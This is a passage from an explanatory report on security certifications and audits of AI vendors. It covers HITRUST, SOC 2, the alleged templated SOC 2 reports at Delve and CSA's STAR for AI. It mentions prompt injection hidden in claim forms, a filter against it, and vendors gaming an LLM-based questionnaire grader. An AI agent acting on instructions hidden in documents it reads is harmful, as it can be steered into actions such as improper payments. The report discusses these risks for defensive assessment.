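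The two-year terms on both of IBM's letters have ended, the later one in October 2026. IBM may well have renewed the certificates, but a reader can't tell from the letters.

### What different readers can do with it

Chinstrap's own executives can see everything, and they are the only readers who don't need anyone's permission. The list of recommended fixes deserves more of their attention than the 97.67, because HITRUST will not require the company to make those fixes.

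Customers often treat the certificate as an entry requirement. Under the University of Pennsylvania's *Minimum Requirements for Third Parties During Assessment*, a supplier gets an "Unsatisfactory" status if it has no current independent report. The examples of such reports include a HITRUST i1 or r2 and a SOC 2 Type 2, but not an e1, so a vendor that earned its ai1 on top of an e1 should check before relying on it. A letter is probably enough for this check. A customer that intends to hand over medical claims needs the full report, because only the full report could show that access controls on the training data fell short.

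A business partner that builds its own product on the Portal can inherit Chinstrap's scores only if Chinstrap publishes the assessment for that purpose, and only until the certificate expires or HITRUST suspends it. An insurer that covers Chinstrap against cyberattacks can use the scores and gaps to decide what to ask before setting a price. If its policy also covered harm from the AI's mistakes, the report would be almost no help in judging that risk, since HITRUST did not assess safety.

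Regulators have mostly not endorsed HITRUST. It began in healthcare, where the US HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations to protect electronic patient records. *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?*, a page from the US health department (HHS), explains that the rule requires regular evaluations but no certificate. An organisation may do the evaluation itself or hire an outside firm. HHS does not endorse or recognise private certifications for this purpose, and holding one does not release an organisation from its legal duties.

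TEFCA, a US framework for exchanging health records nationally, is the one formal exception. The networks at its centre must hold a certificate from a list published by its coordinating body, The Sequoia Project, whose *QHIN Cybersecurity Certification* page shows that it approved the HITRUST r2 in May 2022. The approval does not cover the ai1, which is a separate certificate for AI. The Sequoia Project's *QHIN Security Requirements for Protection of TI* (2023) still requires certified networks to comply with the Security Rule.

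### What ends a certificate's validity

An ai1 certificate lasts 12 months, and HITRUST never extends one. If Chinstrap finishes its next assessment late, it has to stop calling itself certified until the new certificate starts. A company with an r2 can apply for a 90-day bridge certificate to cover the delay, but a company with an ai1 can't.

The letter sets two further conditions. There must be no security event in which someone gains unauthorised access to the assessed systems or their data, and no significant change that might affect Chinstrap's ability to meet the criteria. If either condition is broken, HITRUST investigates and may then revoke the certificate.

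HITRUST's examples of significant changes include moving to a public cloud, switching service providers, selling the company and changing the AI model that the assessor examined. Model changes are likely to be the most common of these for AI vendors, which may replace their models several times a year. HITRUST decides case by case whether a change needs new testing, and it relies on the company to report the change. Chinstrap's customers could not easily detect an unreported model change, because the report does not name the model.

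A new product does not count as a significant change. If Tarnbrook launched a second agent next month, its existing certificate would stay valid but would not cover the new agent. The insurer would notice this only if it compared the product it is buying with the scope section.

A breach can take months to affect the certificate. The company can take up to 60 days to report a suspected incident, and HITRUST then has 30 days to begin its own investigation. If HITRUST suspends the certificate, the company cannot distribute it or call itself certified. It may have to fix the failed controls and score at least as high as before when an assessor retests them. If HITRUST revokes the certificate, the company must wait 90 days after fixing the controls before a new assessment.

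A PDF that a customer has already saved won't show later changes to the certificate's status. The dashboard shows the current status, so the insurer should check it on the day it signs with Tarnbrook and again before each renewal.

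## SOC 2 reports on AI vendors

Business customers ask AI vendors for a SOC 2 report more often than for any other security report. As with HITRUST, the vendor chooses and pays an outside assessor, but for SOC 2 the assessor must be a licensed accounting firm, and it issues the report without a central reviewer reading the file first. The firm gives an opinion on whether the vendor's controls meet a set of general criteria, with no pass mark. A full report can also list the firm's tests and their results.

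The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for certified public accountants in the US, owns the System and Organization Controls (SOC) scheme. SOC reports date from 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, and cover companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors.

Some sellers call a SOC 2 report "SOC 2 certification", a term the AICPA objects to. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki said in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, that examinations differ in what they cover, so a badge would wrongly suggest that every company with a report had done the same things. She also said that a SOC 2 gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit.

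### Five categories, and controls the vendor writes itself

The AICPA groups its *trust services criteria* into five categories:

- security, meaning protection of systems and data against unauthorised access and damage
- availability, meaning that the service runs when the company has promised it will
- processing integrity, meaning that the system handles data completely, accurately and on time
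- confidentiality, which covers information the company has agreed to protect, such as a customer's pricing rules
- privacy, which covers how the company collects, uses, keeps and deletes personal information

A report can cover any combination of these, so the insurer should first check which ones Tarnbrook chose. A report on security alone gives no assurance that the claims agent reads claims accurately. Processing integrity is more relevant to accuracy. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, places several AI controls in this category, including logs of errors in a model's output and checks for drift, a decline in a model's performance over time.

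The criteria in each category come with *points of focus*, which suggest what a suitable control might address. For example, the points of focus for the first availability criterion include measuring current usage and forecasting capacity, according to a mapping by the Secure Controls Framework (2026), a catalogue of controls. A company doesn't have to address every point of focus, as long as its controls meet the criterion.

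The company writes those controls itself. Tarnbrook might manage capacity with an automatic alert at 80% load, while a competitor might have an engineer check the figures every Monday. The accountant judges whether either control is good enough. Unlike a HITRUST customer, who can read the requirements in advance, a SOC 2 customer must read the report to learn which controls the accountant tested.

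### What the report contains

Tarnbrook's management writes a description of the system that covers the service, the software and data behind it, the suppliers, and the main promises to customers. The description also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. For instance, Tarnbrook might assume that the insurer removes the accounts of staff who leave. If the insurer doesn't, a former employee could still give the agent instructions, even if Tarnbrook's report is clean.

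Management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls met the criteria. The accountant tests this assertion and writes an opinion on it, so the report is more than self-attestation. An unqualified opinion, usually called "clean", means the accountant agrees in all important respects. A qualified opinion means the accountant agrees except on stated points, and an adverse opinion means the failures are too serious or widespread for a qualified one. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

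The choice between a Type 1 report (design only) and a Type 2 report (design and operation) matters for AI vendors that change their models often. A Type 1 report dated 31 January can show that Tarnbrook has a sensible procedure for approving new models, but only a Type 2 report covering March can show whether anyone followed it that month.

A Type 2 report also has a table listing each control, the accountant's test of it and the result. According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025), this table is in Section 4. HITRUST's sample report doesn't include this detail on individual tests.

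If a test finds a lapse, the accountant records an *exception*, such as "2 of 25 approvals were missing". The opinion can still be clean if the accountant decides that the criterion was met anyway, so a customer who reads only the opinion may miss the exception. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) also warns about heavy reliance on inquiry, the weakest kind of test, and about the "test of one". Inspecting a single security alert, for example, proves that the software produces alerts, but not that staff dealt with them throughout the period.

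The accountant restricts the full SOC 2 report to specified parties who know enough about the system and the service to understand it. A reader without that knowledge might mistake a minor exception for a serious failure, or overlook the controls that customers must run. A vendor usually asks a prospective customer to sign a confidentiality agreement before sharing the report.

A SOC 3 report is the public version of a SOC 2 report. It uses the same criteria and includes the accountant's opinion, but it leaves out the detailed description of the system and the table of tests, so the public can't see what the accountant tested.

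Readers other than customers also use SOC reports. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars writes in *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026) that regulators treat the reports as evidence of adequate controls and expect companies to fix exceptions, and that investors and lenders depend on a company's assurance status. A status alone gives even less information than a SOC 3, so a board that sees only "SOC 2: clean" on a dashboard should ask which categories and systems the report covers.

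### The criteria and AI

The current trust services criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised their points of focus in 2022. According to IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria*, the AICPA adapted the criteria from the COSO framework, a general model of internal control that companies mostly use for financial reporting. This helps explain why the criteria are broad enough to fit both a payroll processor and an AI vendor. As of early December 2026, the AICPA had proposed AI-specific additions but not put any into force.

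No current SOC 2 criterion mentions training or model development by name, so accounting firms have written their own guidance. Schellman, a large SOC 2 assessor, published *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024). *SOC 2 for AI companies*, from the website soc2auditors, goes further and describes a SOC 2 audit of an AI company as covering the entire machine learning lifecycle. An audit can cover all of it only if the vendor includes training and model development in the scope and writes controls for them.

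In October 2026, the AICPA proposed an update to its SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt it earlier. A 12-month examination period starting on that date would lead to a report around the beginning of 2029.

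The draft would name prompt injection and poisoned training data in SOC 2. Umesh's list does not include theft of model weights or misuse of an agent's permissions, though the existing access criteria apply to both in general terms. If points of focus stay optional, a vendor could still get a clean report without a control for each AI topic, but the change would make it harder for an accountant to overlook the subject.

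*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a second consultation, which opened in November, on the rules for management's description. Those rules matter for AI because a customer would expect the description to include which models a vendor uses and who supplies them.

Vendors that want AI-specific testing sooner can combine SOC 2 with another set of requirements, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Bramwell reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) that the AICPA also announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in October 2026, which pairs SOC 2 with that company's AIUC-1 standard for AI agents.

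### Two clean reports, one of which covers the AI

Suppose the insurer is also considering Ellerby, another invented vendor of claims agents. Tarnbrook and Ellerby each send a Type 2 report on security for January to June, and both opinions are clean.

| Part of the report | Tarnbrook | Ellerby |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Clean | Clean |
| Description | Names the model and explains how a new version replaces the old one | Refers to "AI-powered claims processing" |
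| Control over changes | A manager approves each new model version after tests on past claims | A second developer reviews each change to the code |
| Accountant's test and result | Read the records of all six model changes; one approval came two days late | Read the records of 25 code changes; no exceptions |
| Control over logs | The company records every prompt and agent action, and staff review alerts within a day | The company records staff logins to its servers, and staff review alerts within a day |
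| Accountant's test and result | Traced three test claims into the log and read the records of 25 alerts; no exceptions | Read the login settings and the records of 25 alerts; no exceptions |

Ellerby has no exceptions, which makes it look slightly better on a quick reading, but the accountant never tested a model change. Ellerby rents its model from a supplier, and an engineer can switch models by changing a setting in the supplier's console. This involves no code, so the control doesn't apply. Ellerby also keeps no record of prompts, so if someone hid instructions in a claim form, its staff would struggle to find out afterwards what the agent had read.

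The insurer can't tell any of this from the opinion. Ellerby's description offers a hint, since it barely mentions the model, but Ellerby could describe its model changes in detail without having a control over them. The insurer would see the difference in Section 4, where it could search for words such as "model", "prompt" and "training". If they don't appear, the insurer would have to ask Ellerby and rely on the answer.

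The insurer should also check how each report treats suppliers. If Ellerby's report carves out the company that runs its model, the insurer needs that supplier's own report. Forvis Mazars' *How Tech Companies Can Use SOC Reports for Vendor Risk* (2026) notes that software companies often take on risk from many layers of providers, so the supplier's report may also have carve-outs.

Ellerby's accountant could have objected. The change management criterion covers infrastructure, data, software and procedures, and replacing the model is arguably a change to the software. A firm that understood the product might have required a control for model changes before giving a clean opinion. In *Beyond compliance*, KPMG warns that an auditor who works from a checklist may miss the introduction of AI. The value of a SOC 2 report on an AI vendor therefore depends heavily on the accountant's judgement.

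### Who checks the accountant

US state law reserves SOC 2 examinations for licensed CPAs. The firm must follow the AICPA's attestation standards, which require independence from the client. The Auditing Standards Board writes these standards, as well as those for audits of private companies. Anyone who suspects that a firm isn't following the attestation standards can report it to the state board of accountancy. The PCAOB does not oversee SOC work.

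Another accounting firm does most of the routine checking, in a peer review every three years. For some of these reviews, the AICPA also has a subject expert check the reviewer's conclusions. Unlike HITRUST's review, peer review happens after customers have received the report. If the report on Tarnbrook were faulty, the reviewer might never choose that file, or might open it more than two years later, when the insurer could already have renewed its contract twice.

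Pawlicki also pointed out that peer review covers only firms that enrol in it, and that some people who sign reports may not be licensed CPAs at all. They break state law if they sign fraudulent reports, but a peer reviewer will never see their work. A customer can reduce this risk by checking the firm's licence and asking for its latest peer review report.

### The 2026 warnings about fast reports

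Dozens of software companies now sell tools that help vendors prepare for a SOC 2 examination. The tools connect to a vendor's cloud systems and collect evidence automatically, so staff don't have to send screenshots and spreadsheets. Most of these companies are not CPA firms and can't issue the SOC 2 opinion, so some refer customers to accounting firms in their own networks.

In February 2026, several accountants who help shape the AICPA's SOC 2 guidance told the Journal of Accountancy that this market was putting quality at risk. Some tool companies were promising compliance in weeks or even hours, and some marketing alluded to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. Templated reports are a particular problem for AI vendors because a template written for ordinary cloud software is unlikely to include controls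 over models or prompts. Ellerby's report could easily have come from such a template.

In April, Pawlicki made a more serious charge, alleging that some technology companies had promised clean opinions and drafted the reports themselves, and that CPAs had then signed them without doing an examination. By then the press was covering allegations of fraud, including those against the compliance company Delve, which the next section discusses. Pawlicki also said that most reports come from credible firms, but gave no figures.

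Money is the main reason for concern. An accountant who disappoints one client risks losing one fee, but an accountant who disappoints a tool company may lose every client it refers. An April 2026 article on ethics, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, lists contract terms that can threaten an accountant's independence or breach professional standards. Under some of them, the tool company:

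- sells the examination as part of a package and sets the accountant's fee
- fixes a deadline regardless of how much testing the accountant thinks necessary
- charges the accountant for access to the evidence
- sits in on the accountant's discussions with the client

The article also warns against advertising that guarantees a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate". The AICPA does not ban business arrangements with tool companies, but an accountant who can't reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level must turn down the examination or stop work on it.

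The tool companies reply that automation makes SOC 2 cheaper, more efficient and more accessible. KPMG agrees that it can reduce costs, especially for smaller businesses, and that software can monitor hundreds of technical controls continuously. That can be an advantage over an accountant who reads 25 records. But the software checks only the systems it is connected to. It may confirm that encryption is on in every database it monitors but miss a database that nobody added, which in Tarnbrook's case might be the one holding the training data.

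Many of the accountants who issued these warnings work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a stake in the argument. But their claim about copied reports is easy to test, and in May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers how. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the method. Reviewers should look at how a firm uses outside platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. One SOC 2 file is often not enough, so if the risk looks high, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with those from earlier years.

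Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't adapt its work to the client. If the reviewer concludes that the work broke professional standards in important respects, the engagement counts as "nonconforming". The firm may then receive a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider check its finished work. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews early, from 1 June, to help them choose which engagements to examine.

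Comparing an accounting firm's SOC 2 reports on different clients should expose crude copying. It is less likely to catch a firm that changes the wording for each client but does little testing. Some overlap is also innocent, since many vendors use the same cloud services and need similar controls. A large customer can make this comparison without waiting for a peer reviewer. For example, an insurer that holds one firm's reports on several vendors can compare the Section 4 tables to see whether the tests of its AI vendor differ from those of its payroll company.

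## The Delve allegations: when the verification itself is in doubt

Delve sold software that helped companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar reports, and it offered clients a network of auditors. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build the company, and its valuation quickly reached $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve of writing auditors' conclusions for them, which Delve denies.

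Several of Delve's clients sell AI products, including Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow. The case is evidence about how far to trust a report on an AI company, but not about tests of AI controls, because the disputed reports cover ordinary security.

### How the files became public

In late December 2025, several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email. It warned them that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports, and alleged that Delve had produced the reports itself. Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote to clients that the allegations were false and their reports were valid, but also confirmed that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports.

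That reply appears in the March article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), which published the files with an analysis. The author claims to work for a Delve client and to have compared notes with people at other clients. The author also admits some complicity, saying that their employer adopted minutes of a board meeting that never happened and said nothing when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questionnaire.

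### What the drafts contain

DeepDelver counted 575 files: 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports. A sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appears in 493 of the 494 reports. That figure counts only reports that share the sentence, though people have repeated it as a count of nearly identical reports. Other sentences, one of them ungrammatical, appear in 492 or 493 files. The exception was Duos Edge, part of a listed company, which had written its own system description. Its controls and the auditor's conclusions still matched those in the other reports.

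The test results are more suspicious than the shared descriptions. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. All 259 also record that no customer left and no significant staff roles changed during the period. For a control requiring cyber insurance, all 259 give the result that there were no incidents, which is irrelevant to whether the company was insured.

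Some of these coincidences are less likely than others. Suppose each company had a 1% chance of a reportable incident during its period. The chance that all 259 avoided one would be about 7%, which is unlikely but possible. If each had a 5% chance of losing a customer, the chance that none did would be about one in 600,000. Both rates are invented, but a young software company could easily lose customers faster than that.

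Someone also appears to have written the conclusions before any testing. Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results, though the clients had not yet filled in the highlighted gaps for their signature, company description and network diagram. A draft for a company called "g", apparently a test entry, also had an auditor's report. Another draft had one accounting firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

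### What the files can and cannot prove

If the files are genuine, hundreds of drafts came from a common template that already contained favourable results. Delve has confirmed that the spreadsheet was real and linked to drafts, but it has not confirmed that every published file is genuine.

DeepDelver says the final reports have the same wording as the drafts, apart from a digital signature. DeepDelver shows this for clients such as Ziina and Cluely, but asserts it for the rest. The comparison matters because an auditor could in principle have tested the controls and corrected the drafts before issuing the final reports.

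Even identical final reports would not prove that the auditors skipped testing, because an auditor could run real tests and leave the template's wording unchanged. The auditors' working papers would settle this, but they are not in the leak. Readers also can't tell from the drafts who wrote the template or whether any particular client had poor security.

The author's experience is the more direct evidence of false results. In the standard text, the auditor samples new contractors and finds no exceptions, but the author's company had no contractors. It also had no cyber insurance or daily backups, although the text records tests of both. Outsiders can't check these claims while the company stays anonymous.

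The article also overstates its case in places. The author opens by alleging that Delve generated identical reports for all clients, including Lovable, but concedes much later that a different auditor, Prescient Assurance, wrote Lovable's report and that the report's tests and conclusions look specific to Lovable.

### Delve's denial

The company replied point by point in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

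| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve writes the reports and auditors just sign them | Delve issues no reports. It shows auditors the evidence and gives customers a draft to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and they alone issue the final reports and opinions |
| The auditors are Indian "certification mills" behind US front companies | Customers can bring their own auditor or choose from a network of independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use |
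| The reports come from one template | Most platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so overlap is normal. Auditors provide the templates, and Delve does not dictate the final reports |
| Delve gives clients fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | The minutes, policies and forms are starting points, and customers are responsible for reviewing, changing and finalising them |
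| Only 14 integrations are real, and the rest are forms and screenshots | Delve supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices |

The point about overlap is fair, but standard controls don't explain why 259 companies had the same results, and Delve does not mention those results in its response.

Delve also confirms that customers get a draft report before auditors test the controls. It does not say whether that draft already contains test results. If auditors supplied a template with the results filled in, they would bear more of the blame, but a customer relying on the report would be no better off.

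About two weeks after the article, Delve published a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik apologised for the inconvenience to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests (simulated break-ins). It was removing auditors that did not meet its standards, giving customers direct contact with their auditors, and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". None of this amounts to an admission of fraud, though the last measure implies that Delve had been automating some part of the audit process.

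Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack. According to him, an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data including the audit spreadsheet, and used it in a smear campaign. The December email had blamed human error, but both could be true, since an attacker can copy a file that someone has left open. If his account is right, it damages the author's credibility, but it doesn't explain the 259 results.

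The accounting firm Accorp is named on most of the drafts. Development Corporate, a business blog, reports that Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. The blog also describes further leaked screenshots, including one of an internal tool called "Selin's Report Generator". These descriptions are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than the drafts themselves.

### What happened next

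Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company and removed it from its directory. Hills writes in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. An investor's decision to end a relationship doesn't establish whether the reports were false.

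The AI companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Another client, Scape, told its customers within a day or so that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve (*Our response to the Delve compliance report*, 2026). That may well be true, but it is self-attestation, and Scape's customers had presumably wanted a SOC 2 report so that they wouldn't have to rely on that.

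A security incident at another of Delve's AI clients, LiteLLM, drew attention to the case. LiteLLM makes open-source software that lets developers use many AI models through one interface. AllMind's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about ‘fake compliance’*, a news summary, reports that malware had infected the project, although LiteLLM had obtained two security certifications through Delve. The summary does not link the infection to the certifications, and companies with sound audits suffer attacks too. To establish a link, an investigator would need to identify the control that failed, then show that the audit had covered it and that honest testing would have exposed the weakness.

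The AICPA aimed its response at the whole SOC 2 market. In May 2026 it told peer reviewers to compare several of a firm's reports, in guidance that does not name Delve. Before the allegations appeared, it was already exploring a "SOC Quality Center", which Journal of Accountancy describes as a possible badge of quality for participating firms. The proposed new SOC 2 criteria followed in October, but they would not stop an accountant from signing a report without doing the work.

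State accountancy boards can discipline a licensed firm, and a client or customer could sue. Neither Delve's two statements nor the AICPA's spring publications mention discipline, a regulator's finding or a court judgment. All date from before June 2026, so they do not show whether anyone has taken legal or disciplinary action since.

### Which safeguards should have caught it

If the allegations are true, the client's managers were the first people who could have noticed, since they knew whether their board met. DeepDelver's company knew that Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them. The process took about four hours, plus two for each employee. Doing the work properly later took more than 200 hours.

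The assessor had the next chance to catch this. An accountant who asked a company with no contractors for a list of them would have found nobody to sample. Attempting the test would have been enough to reveal the problem, without any expert judgement.

An accountant may have had a financial reason not to look closely. DeepDelver estimates that over the previous six months, more than 99% of Delve's clients used either Accorp or Gradient, a firm that issued ISO 27001 certificates. The AICPA treats heavy dependence on one tool company's referrals as a threat to independence. Journal of Accountancy reports that under the AICPA's ethics guidance, the accountant must also be independent of the tool company, as well as the client, if the tool company counts as a "responsible party" in the examination. Whether Delve counted as one would depend on what it did for each client.

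An honest assessor can still miss false evidence. In Lovable's case, DeepDelver believes Delve misled Prescient, which wrote its own tests but received the same board minutes that other Delve clients had. An auditor with one such client has little reason to doubt the minutes, but an auditor with five could notice that all five sets were the same.

Those who supervise assessors had a better chance of seeing the pattern, but a peer reviewer who opened only one file would have had nothing to compare it with. A central reviewer like HITRUST would have had all 259 sets of results to compare, though it might still have missed carefully varied forgeries.

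The last safeguard was customers' own checks, which seem to have worked where customers made them. Many large buyers never opened the report, according to DeepDelver, but stricter ones asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment behind it. DeepDelver's company had never had a penetration test, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. Those buyers protected themselves but didn't warn anyone else. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so each buyer usually saw only one, and an outsider could compare hundreds only after a leak.

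### Checks a customer can make

A customer can start by checking the accountant's licence on CPAverify, a free public lookup tool with data from the state boards (Bramwell, 2025, *NASBA Revamps Databases of Licensed CPAs and CPA Firms*). The AICPA also has a public file of peer reviews, but according to Secureframe's *AICPA peer review*, firms can choose to hide their results. The customer then has to ask the firm for its peer review report.

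| Check | Warning sign | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the accounting firm's licence | No licence, or a number that belongs to another firm | A licensed firm that did no testing |
| Read the firm's latest peer review | The firm isn't enrolled, or the reviewer found deficiencies | Poor work since the review, or in files the reviewer didn't open |
| Contact the firm through details found independently | The firm doesn't recognise the report | A firm that knowingly signed a false report |
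| Compare the tests and results with another of the firm's reports | Different businesses have the same results or the same typing errors | Fabrication with varied wording |
| Compare the results with known facts | The report records no departing customers, but the vendor lost one | False results about things the customer can't see |
| Match the categories claimed to the controls tested | Management claims all five categories, but the tests cover only security | False results within the categories tested |
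| Ask for a document behind one control | The vendor can't produce its penetration test or risk assessment | A forged document |

A customer could have spotted the mismatch in categories within a few minutes from a single report, without any outside information. DeepDelver found it in every Type 2 report that Accorp had signed for Delve's clients.

According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), one of the allegations is that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. A customer normally can't see when someone drafted a conclusion, but can ask the accountant when testing took place and who did it. The customer has good reason to ask if the opinion was signed a day after a six-month period ended.

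A low price can also be a clue that the verification is unreliable. DeepDelver says Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Customers rarely see what a vendor paid, but the vendor's executives do. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urges boards to question the reliability of firms that offer cheap, easy assurance.

Executives who hold a doubtful report can compare each test in it with what their company really does, which their customers can't. IANS Research advises Delve's clients to make this comparison, to get written confirmation that their auditor was independent, and to narrow any security claims they can't support.

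No single warning sign proves fraud. Suppose Ellerby, the invented vendor whose accountant never tested a model change, sends the insurer a report saying no customers left between January and June. The insurer knows a rival insurer stopped using Ellerby in April. Ellerby might explain that the contract formally ended in July, which the insurer could confirm from the termination notice. If Ellerby can't explain the discrepancy, the insurer should ask the accountant which records it used for that test, and should not rely on the other results until it gets an answer.

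## STAR for AI: self-assessment, machine grading and outside audit in one scheme

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, runs STAR for AI, which accepts three kinds of evidence about the same set of controls. A vendor can describe its controls in a questionnaire, have an AI system grade the answers, or also have an outside auditor assess the controls. The CSA launched the scheme in October 2025 as an extension of its public registry of cloud security assessments, which already had thousands of entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

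### The AI Controls Matrix

The controls come from CSA's AI Controls Matrix, first published in 2025. Version 1.1, from July 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It includes everything in CSA's older matrix for cloud services, and much of it therefore concerns ordinary matters such as encryption and data centres. The model security domain has 13 controls against threats such as poisoning and theft of model weights. CSA sets the objectives in advance, as HITRUST does with its requirements, whereas a company with a SOC 2 report writes its own controls.

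The matrix also assigns each control to one or more of five parties. *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026) lists them as the cloud provider, the model provider, the application provider, the customer, and the "orchestrated service provider", a category for services that connect models to other software. If Tarnbrook built its claims agent on another company's model, it could answer some questions by saying that company is responsible for the control.

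The questionnaire based on the matrix has 320 yes-or-no questions. Vendors are expected to explain how each control works, what evidence exists and where their responsibility ends. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lets a vendor answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it records the gaps, a plan to fix them and a target date, so a customer who only counts the "yes" answers would miss those gaps.

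### One control, three kinds of evidence

Control AIS-15 in the matrix deals with prompt injection. Suppose Tarnbrook answers that it has this control. It says a filter removes hidden instructions from claim forms before the agent reads them, and an employee must approve every payment.

| Level | What Tarnbrook provides | Who or what examines it | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The written answer | Nobody outside Tarnbrook | Tarnbrook claims to have the control |
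| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | The same written answer | CSA's AI system | The questionnaire as a whole met CSA's standard for a good self-assessment |
| Level 2, current rules | The graded questionnaire, and access for an auditor | The AI system, then a certification body or accounting firm | An outsider has assessed Tarnbrook against the matrix, within the agreed scope |

Now suppose Tarnbrook's engineers switched the filter off in March because it was blocking genuine claims, and nobody updated the questionnaire. The Level 1 entry would stay the same, and the AI system would be grading the same text, with nothing in it to justify a lower grade. An auditor who asked to see the filter's settings or logs could find the problem.

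It is less certain that the auditor would look that closely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) gives auditors a maturity model for scoring how well an organisation implements and manages each area of control. If one score covers all of application security, good code reviews could make up for a missing filter, much as high scores can offset a zero at HITRUST. Auditors of management systems also tend to work from records and interviews. The insurer should therefore ask whether anyone tested the agent with a claim form containing hidden instructions.

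### What the machine grader sees

Valid-AI-ted uses a large language model to grade a vendor's questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced it in June 2025 for cloud services, with a score for each question and domain. It added a version for the AI questionnaire that November.

The tool grades what the vendor has written. *Valid-AI-ted* (Reavis, 2025), the launch article by CSA's chief executive, describes a long-term goal of a registry that draws on system settings and audit logs. The current scheme page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, still describes the tool as automated validation of the questionnaire, without a third-party audit. A vendor can mention its logs in an answer, but the grade doesn't show that the logs exist. HITRUST's analysts, by comparison, at least see the evidence the assessor collected.

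CSA has described the badge in two ways. At the June launch, it said a pass gives assurance that the vendor took care over the self-assessment and "achieved a robust security baseline". In November, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said the badge reflects the self-assessment's completeness, clarity and governance maturity. The second description is closer to what a text grader can establish, although the grader's only evidence of maturity is the vendor's own account.

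The grade still has some value because a specific answer is easier to disprove than a vague one, even though nobody has tested either. CSA found that vendors' answers varied widely in quality and that customers had to interpret them on their own. A grader can reject an answer such as "we take prompt injection seriously", which pushes Tarnbrook to describe its filter. The insurer can then ask to see the filter or write it into the contract.

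A pass is less informative because vendors can retry. At the June launch, vendors that were not CSA members normally paid $595 and could revise and resubmit up to ten times. Members paid nothing beyond their membership fee and could resubmit without limit.

Suppose a set of answers has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance of failing all 11 attempts is 0.8^11, or about 9%, so a non-member vendor has about a 91% chance of passing at least once. If the chance per attempt were 5%, a non-member making 11 attempts would still pass about 43% of the time, and a member making 45 would pass about 90% of the time.

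Real attempts are not independent. A grader may give the same text much the same score each time, which would make blind repetition less useful. But the vendor also receives feedback on each control within minutes, so its later attempts should be better than its first. Tarnbrook could respond to a low score on AIS-15 by building a filter or by writing a more convincing description of one, and either could earn it the badge.

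CSA also licenses the scoring rubric and the tool's prompts to companies that sell compliance software. This lets a vendor check its answers before submitting them, but a software company could also write standard answers that score well and give them to every client, much as Delve gave its clients standard policies.

### What an ISO certificate proves

Level 2 adds an outside audit, usually based on an ISO standard. A company that follows ISO/IEC 27001 must identify its information security risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI and covers ethics and reliability as well as security.

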